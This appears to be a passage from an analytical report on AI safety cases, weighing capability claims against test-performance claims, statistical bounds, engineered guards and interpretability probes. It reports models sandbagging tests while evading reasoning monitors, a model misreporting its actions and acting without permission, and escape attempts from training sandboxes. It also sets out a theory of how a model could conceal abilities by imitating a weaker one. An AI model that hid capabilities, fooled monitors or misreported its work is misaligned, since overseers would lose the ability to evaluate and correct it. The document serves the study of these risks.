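The *Safety overview* also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected. Because OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, the result is evidence more of capability than of propensity. It still weakens monitoring, one of the safeguards the release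 depends on. It also makes future inability arguments harder to support, because evaluators can't rule out sandbagging just by reading the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's posts on safety cases extend the argument to training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the company's September guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. The guidelines rest on alignment, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should check training tasks for ways to cheat, limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and keep records that nobody can alter. Alerts should be able to pause a training run automatically.

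thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The doubt is reasonable, because a list of good practices doesn't explain why they are enough for a particular model.

In November, OpenAI partly did this by explaining which protections it relies on at each stage. During training, it can't yet fully rely on alignment, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring and gives models no live internet access. Alignment matters more once employees or customers give the model wider access. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

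This argument still contains an inability claim. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training environment, and if they fail, that is some evidence that the model in training would fail too. As with any control argument, the developer has to ask whether the attackers tried hard enough and whether the next model will be better at escaping.

OpenAI has also made a release decision on propensity alone, without needing to show that the new model was more capable. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. Once a developer concedes that a model could cause severe harm, a fall in reliability can be enough to stop a release.

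Outsiders are starting to check such claims. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
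- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim may be the hardest to defend, given what OpenAI reported about Astra. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

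### What precaution costs

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. It said the changes it made after the Hugging Face incident also caused "great cost and delays" to its research. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI later halted training and tests of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September.

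Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits on Astra also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws. If attackers have another model that is nearly as capable, the restriction may do more harm than good. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

These drawbacks make it important to know when "cannot rule out" is a good reason to act. Read literally, the phrase applies to every model, since no number of failed tests proves that a model lacks a capability. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic merely treats as if it had. The difference matters little to users, because the same safeguards apply. But saying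 "cannot rule out" lets a developer avoid calling its model dangerous, and could also let the developer avoid any commitment that depends on a firm finding.

The objection doesn't defeat the practice, because developers have not said of every model that they can't rule a capability out. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, so its failure to do so for Opus 4 was informative. To keep such findings informative, a developer should state before testing which results would rule the capability out. If no result could, the finding reflects only the developer's policy.

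A developer also needs some estimate of how likely the harm is. Suppose stronger safeguards cost $100 million and the harm would cost $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The safeguards are worth their cost if they reduce the chance of that harm by more than one in 2,000. A developer can reasonably think the reduction is larger than this for Opus 4 or Astra, even if it can't prove it, but nobody would think so for GPT-2.

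OpenAI has since proposed a threshold that would be easier to apply. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The level would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Developers can calculate perplexity exactly, so they would rarely be unsure whether a model had passed the limit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in the harm they could do.

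## Whether a safety case should rest on capability or on performance

As the central claim of a safety case, a developer can claim that the model lacks a capability, which bears directly on safety but is hard to check, or claim only what the model did in tests, which is easier to check but covers much less. Measures such as perplexity involve a similar trade-off, because they are easy to check but a poor guide to harm. Some safety engineers would avoid both claims about the model and rely on simpler equipment around it.

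### The argument for capability

The argument for resting the case on a capability claim runs as follows:

1. People will use the model under conditions that the tests did not cover.
2. The model has to be safe under those conditions too.
3. A record of performance covers only the test conditions.
4. The safety case therefore has to rest on a claim about what the model would do in use, which is a claim about its capability.

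Premise 1 is hardly in doubt for a general-purpose model, but a developer could try to make it false by restricting how people use the model. If a company offers a model only as an insurance helpdesk, with a fixed prompt and no tools, testers can come close to reproducing the conditions of use. But customers still write their own messages, and someone who wants to misuse the service may write one the testers didn't think of.

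One objection to premise 2 is that no model could meet its standard, because almost any model could do almost anything with enough further training. For example, someone with enough money could keep training a harmless chatbot until it could break into networks. If "cannot" means "could not after any amount of training", nearly every claim that a model cannot do something is false.

The developer can reply by limiting the claim to stated resources and a stated period, such as an attacker with $10,000 and six months. This limit is legitimate because an attacker who has to supply most of the training gets little from the model and could just as well start from another one, so releasing this model adds little to the danger. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that, as long as AI systems don't significantly exceed human abilities, governments and other well-resourced attackers may find it easier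 to pursue their goals directly than to invest in drawing out what a model can do. That would change if a model offered them something new or made attacks much cheaper, so the developer has to reconsider the limit as models improve.

An inability claim needs a time limit because better software around the model can quickly change the test result. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software weaknesses. With new software around it, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. An inability claim based on the 5% result would have failed as soon as attackers had similar software.

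A developer who draws conclusions about untested conditions from tests, as engineers constantly do, has made a capability claim and should give reviewers a reason for the inference. This common practice therefore doesn't show that Premise 3 is too strict. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the task as demonstrating "what a system cannot be made to do", and recommends treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. On this view, testers should try to refute the developer's claim, and a failed attempt is evidence for the claim only to the extent that the attempt could have succeeded.

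### The argument for performance

A sceptic might answer that nobody can see what a model would do, so a capability claim asks reviewers to take too much on trust. The argument for claiming only performance runs as follows:

1. Developers want their models to pass, so outsiders must be able to check the claims in a safety case.
2. Outsiders can check a claim about performance by reading the records and repeating the tests.
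3. They cannot check a capability claim in this way, because it covers conditions nobody has tried.
4. The safety case should therefore claim only what the model did in tests.

Premise 1 has wide support. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from the results to the claim. A capability claim need not be fragile in the second sense if the developer can defend that step.

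Premise 2 is true only if outsiders have the same version of the model, the same tools and enough computing power. Developers can solve most of this problem by keeping old versions of the model and giving testing organisations access to them.

The main problem with premise 3 is that outsiders can check a capability claim by trying to refute it. If a developer claims that no attacker with $10,000 could succeed, a test team can try with the same budget. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that tests can refute claims about an AI system's behaviour but cannot prove the absence of defects, which formal verification can do for traditional systems. A false claim could therefore go unrefuted for a long time, but reviewers don't have to take capability claims entirely on trust.

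A more serious problem with the conclusion is that the claim left in the safety case doesn't establish safety. Ten independent laboratories could repeat the developer's 50 attempts to break into the practice network, and fail every time, without learning what a better-equipped attacker could do.

Defenders of performance claims can reply that developers should run better tests. *Position* (2026) argues for testing an agent together with its environment, and for examining its actions and strategy as well as whether it succeeded. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the absence of a capability as a hypothesis to test against a stated success rate. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, testers need 299 independent attempts without a success, or 473 with one. The test that allows no successes is demanding,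 because even a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once in 299 about a quarter of the time.

Better tests would help, but critics have identified limits that remain. Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can change a person's belief, given a fixed testing budget. Suppose that a safe model never succeeds at a task and a dangerous one succeeds with some fixed chance on each attempt. Fifty failures then favour the hypothesis that the model is safe by the following factors:

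| Dangerous model's chance of success per attempt | How strongly 50 failures favour "safe" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 194 to 1 |
| 5.8% | 20 to 1 |
| 1% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.05 to 1 |

Kaur finds that above a certain rate, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single reproduced success would be for the opposite conclusion. If a reproduced success counts as 20-to-1 evidence, as in the earlier example of a scoring error, that rate is about 5.8% for 50 attempts. Well below that rate, a fixed set of test questions of any practical size provides little evidence.

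Barnett and Thiergart add that there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have brought out everything a model can do. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from information it finds while working. They accept that tests could in principle assess misuse, if evaluators were better than attackers at finding and eliciting dangerous capabilities. Evaluators might have that advantage if they can fine-tune a model and attackers can't. But the safety case then depends on nobody stealing the parameters, and a developer that publishes them loses the advantage.

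Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural evidence is often adequate to establish "narrow capability bounds" but not to rule out catastrophic capabilities or hidden objectives. An inability argument can claim a narrow bound, such as "the model cannot complete this class of network attack with these tools", or something much broader, such as "the model cannot cause a catastrophe". Seth and Sankarapu doubt the broader claims mainly because a model that hides a property during tests produces the same record as a model without it.

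### When the model may not cooperate

Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) develops that last point into a mathematical theory. It describes both models and evaluators by the inputs they can tell apart. These distinctions partition the possible inputs into groups. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates.

In Mahran's example, the inputs are 20 worked solutions, one with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning for each final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer, so it can't distinguish between two solutions that share one. To pass, a model must return a solution with the same final answer as the one it received.

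- A model that reads the reasoning and the answers can pass by always returning a valid solution with the right final answer.
- A model that reads only the answers can pass with exactly the same replies.
- A model that misreads 8 as 3 must give the same reply to solutions ending in 3 and in 8, so it fails on one of them.

Passing therefore shows that a model is at least as sharp as the judge, but not how much sharper it is. A failure doesn't show that the model misses a distinction unless the model was cooperating, because a sharper model could fail deliberately.

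The same reasoning gives a result about sandbagging. If a model is at least as sharp as some weaker model, there is a way for it to give exactly the weaker model's replies, and nobody who sees only its behaviour could tell the two apart. Mahran concludes that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated. The result depends on several assumptions:

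- A model's reply depends only on how it perceives the input.
- The model carries no memory from one input to the next. Any randomness in its replies counts as part of the input.
- The model either tells two inputs apart or doesn't, with nothing in between.
- The imitation is exact.
- The model stays the same throughout.

Real models violate some of these assumptions. They can often distinguish two inputs only partly or some of the time, and agents with memory carry information between tasks. Mahran acknowledges both limits. The theory also shows only that suitable replies exist. A real model would have to work out how the weaker model would behave and then choose to copy it. If it made mistakes, evaluators might notice something odd, but they could recognise it as concealment only if they knew how an honest weak model behaves.

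The sharpness condition excludes few language models. By Mahran's definition, a system that can copy its input separates every input from every other, even if it understands none of them. Language models can usually copy their prompts, so for them the result is little more than the logical point that nobody can distinguish two models by their replies if the replies are the same. That is enough to defeat a safety case that relies on behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that successful concealment is likely.

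A capable model that imitated a weak one exactly on every input, in use as well as in tests, would do no more damage than the weak model, as long as nobody changed it. The danger comes from a model that imitates weakness only when it detects a test.

Fine-tuning seems to avoid the problem because it changes the model's parameters. Mahran counts the fine-tuned model as a different model, so a result about a fixed model doesn't contradict researchers' finding that fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovers a hidden ability.

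However, those findings fall outside the theory only when fine-tuning succeeds. An inability argument needs a model that still fails after fine-tuning. That fine-tuned model is also a fixed model and could in principle still be imitating a weaker one, so the theory applies to its failures just as it did to the original model's.

Fine-tuning lets the developer replace the assumption that the model cooperated with a better one, that training on good examples would have overcome any concealment. This assumption mostly held in the experiments on locked models, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody could write training examples for kinds of software weakness that no human knows about.

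The assumption also matters less for misuse than for harm a model might cause by itself. An ability that a model conceals from everyone is of little use to an attacker, but a model acting on its own could use abilities that no human managed to bring out.

### Trusting the model as little as possible

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the engineers who published Assurance 2.0, would rest the safety case on neither capability nor performance. Their argument in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) is roughly this:

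1. Some systems could do so much harm that people need very high confidence in their safety.
2. Testing alone can't provide that confidence, so engineers also need a thorough understanding of how the critical parts work.
3. Nobody has such an understanding of AI components, because training produces their inner workings from examples.
4. Simpler parts, which engineers do understand, can guard against an AI component's mistakes.
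5. The safety case should therefore rest on the simpler parts and trust the AI component as little as possible.

For example, a warehouse robot might use a neural network to plan its path, while a simple device cuts the power to its wheels whenever a laser scanner detects something within a metre. The safety case then depends on the scanner, the device and the brakes, not on how well the network plans. Bloomfield and Rushby write in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that attention is shifting from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue that engineers need the opposite.

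Premise 1 doesn't apply to every use of AI, and a developer that needs only moderate confidence may be able to get it from tests. Few engineers would dispute premise 2 for very low failure rates, given what happened when people tried to measure them for flight software. Premise 3 could become false if researchers learn to read a model's internal workings.

Premise 4 has some experimental support. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) studied an agent system in which rules outside the AI model decided which actions were valid. The five properties the rules were meant to enforce survived when the researchers removed, interrupted, replaced and corrupted the model. The paper argues that this was worth testing even though the rules were designed for that purpose, because people also need to know whether a database designed to keep its records consistent does so under load. It doesn't count one of the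 five properties as tested under load, because no false claim reached the checkpoint.

General-purpose models may have no such surroundings, which is a problem for premise 4. A guard has to recognise danger, which for the warehouse robot only means measuring a distance. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that any interactive system needs an accurate model of its world to behave effectively. A chatbot's world includes its users' intentions. Whether instructions for testing a server's defences are harmful depends on who owns the server, and a guard that could judge this well might need to be almost as complex as the chatbot. No later safeguard can take back a dangerous answer once a user has read it, and someone who downloads a model's parameters can run it without any guard.

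An organisation that uses a general-purpose model for one particular job can still build a suitable environment around it. A bank might let a model draft payments while conventional software enforces spending limits and checks every recipient against an approved list. The approach is therefore more useful to a developer's customers than to the developer. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier developers don't currently publish safety cases that these customers could build into their own. In their work on RobotCorp, the fictional robotics company, they also raised several problems of timing. The response to a detected problem may be delayed, the model may become more capable while the claim is in force, and faulty code may already be in products that customers have bought.

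As with any control argument, the developer may also have to show that the model can't get around the safeguard. Software can't tamper with a physical power switch that has no network connection, but a model may be able to tamper with a filter running on the same computers. Barrett and colleagues list attacks on the safety infrastructure as one possible route to harm.

### Evidence from inside the model

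Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal activity. It could support a capability claim directly, by showing that the model lacks something the harmful task requires. It could also do so indirectly, by showing that the model was trying when it failed. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot scheme in which outside verifiers would reproduce three types of internal evidence:

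- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether an answer is deceptive.
- Activation patching, in which researchers change the activity of chosen components to find out which ones a behaviour depends on.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training.

Direct support is a long way off. Seth and Sankarapu's own example is a model that reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. That property concerns propensity, so confirming it wouldn't show that the model is unable to help. Mahran also proves that probes have the same one-sided limit as behavioural tests. Different probe readings for two inputs show that the model represents them differently, but identical readings don't show that it represents them the same way, because the probe may miss a difference.

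Indirect support looks more promising. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If those rates carried over to the practice network, a probe should flag about 48 of the 50 attempts by a model that was hiding its ability every time, and probably one or none by a model that was trying every time. That would be strong evidence about whether the model was trying, which is the assumption that behavioural tests do least to support.

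These rates may not hold for a model that conceals an ability for its own reasons, though. They come from concealment scenarios that researchers set up, and such a model might show different internal signs. The detector in the auditing game also reacted to harmless habits. Still, internal evidence has an advantage over a model's written reasoning because the model can't shape it as easily. Mahran shows that an extra source of evidence limits what a model can hide if the model can't influence that source and evaluators check it against the others.

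Interpretability's record so far is mixed. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with interpretability tools did much better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the tools, since the other team also had less information. Seth and Sankarapu also cite studies in which sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious method for breaking a model's internal activity into meaningful features, did worse than simple probes.

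Scale and access are further obstacles. According to Seth and Sankarapu, verifiers could already run probes and smaller patching experiments in secure computing environments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching experiments on models above 405 billion parameters are still a goal. Independent verifiers also rarely get the access they need.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their scheme is that it could replace one kind of fragile evidence with another. To address this, they propose requiring all three types of evidence to agree, setting minimum standards that the developer can't lower, and publishing failures to reproduce a result. If the scheme doesn't work, they think governments should ask developers to prove narrower claims. For now, it seems reasonable for a developer to use a probe as a check on whether a model was trying, but not as the main evidence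 that the model lacks an ability.

### A combined claim for the 50 attempts

The arguments for capability and for performance conflict only if a safety case must rest on just one of them. A developer can claim that a model lacks a capability within stated limits, cite test results as evidence, and argue for each step from those results to the claim. Outsiders can then check the results directly and look for weaknesses in each step.

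Take the more careful version of the 50 attempts, in which the evaluators removed the model's refusals, gave it good tools and fine-tuned it on correct solutions. Suppose also that the break-in takes 20 steps, that the model never got past the sixth, and that each attempt costs about $1,000. The developer's claim might read:

> For six months after release, an attacker who tries to use version 1.0 of this model to break into a network at least as well defended as our practice network is unlikely to succeed, even if they get past the model's refusals and filters. This claim covers attackers with up to $5,000, publicly available tools and no access to the parameters.

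The argument for it would include at least these steps:

| Step | Support | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed all 50 attempts | Complete logs, and engineers who confirmed that the break-in was possible | A fault in the network or the scoring |
| Under those conditions, it succeeds on fewer than 5.8% of attempts | The 95% upper bound for 50 independent attempts | A flaw that many of the attempts shared |
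| It was not hiding its ability | Fine-tuning that brought out the same skill in a model known to have it, and a probe that found no sign of concealment | Concealment that survives fine-tuning and evades the probe |
| The attacker would have no more help than the evaluators gave | A record of the evaluators' tools, spending and training examples | Theft of the parameters, or a better public tool that the evaluators missed |
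| New tools will not close the gap within six months | The 14 steps the model never reached, and a record of how much new tools helped earlier models | A tool that takes the model most of the way |
| The real networks covered by the claim are at least as hard to enter | A comparison of their defences with the practice network's | A common weakness that the practice network lacked |

Only the first row is purely about performance. Each later row needs its own evidence, and a reviewer could accept the first four rows but still reject the claim because the practice network was unrealistic.

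Writing the argument out also exposes a weakness in the numbers. An attacker with $5,000 could make five attempts, and at a success rate of 5.8% would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Many reviewers would reasonably refuse to release a model on that basis. To lower the upper bound on that chance to 5%, the evaluators would need 293 failures in a row, which would cost $293,000 at $1,000 per attempt.

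The developer could instead rely on how far the model was from finishing. Stopping at step 6 of 20 every time suggests that the true success rate is far below 5.8%, but no established law converts 14 missing steps into a probability. The developer should therefore present this inference as a judgement, give its reasons and let reviewers disagree.

The developer also has to keep watching for the defeaters in the last column after release. Feakins and colleagues stress that in established industries a safety case is a working document from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Even a fall in the price of an attempt could defeat the claim. If an attempt cost $5 instead of $1,000, the attacker's $5,000 would buy 1,000 attempts, and the 50 failures would no longer provide a useful bound. The developer would then need much stronger evidence of inability, or would have to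 limit how many attempts a user can make and defend that limit in a control argument.
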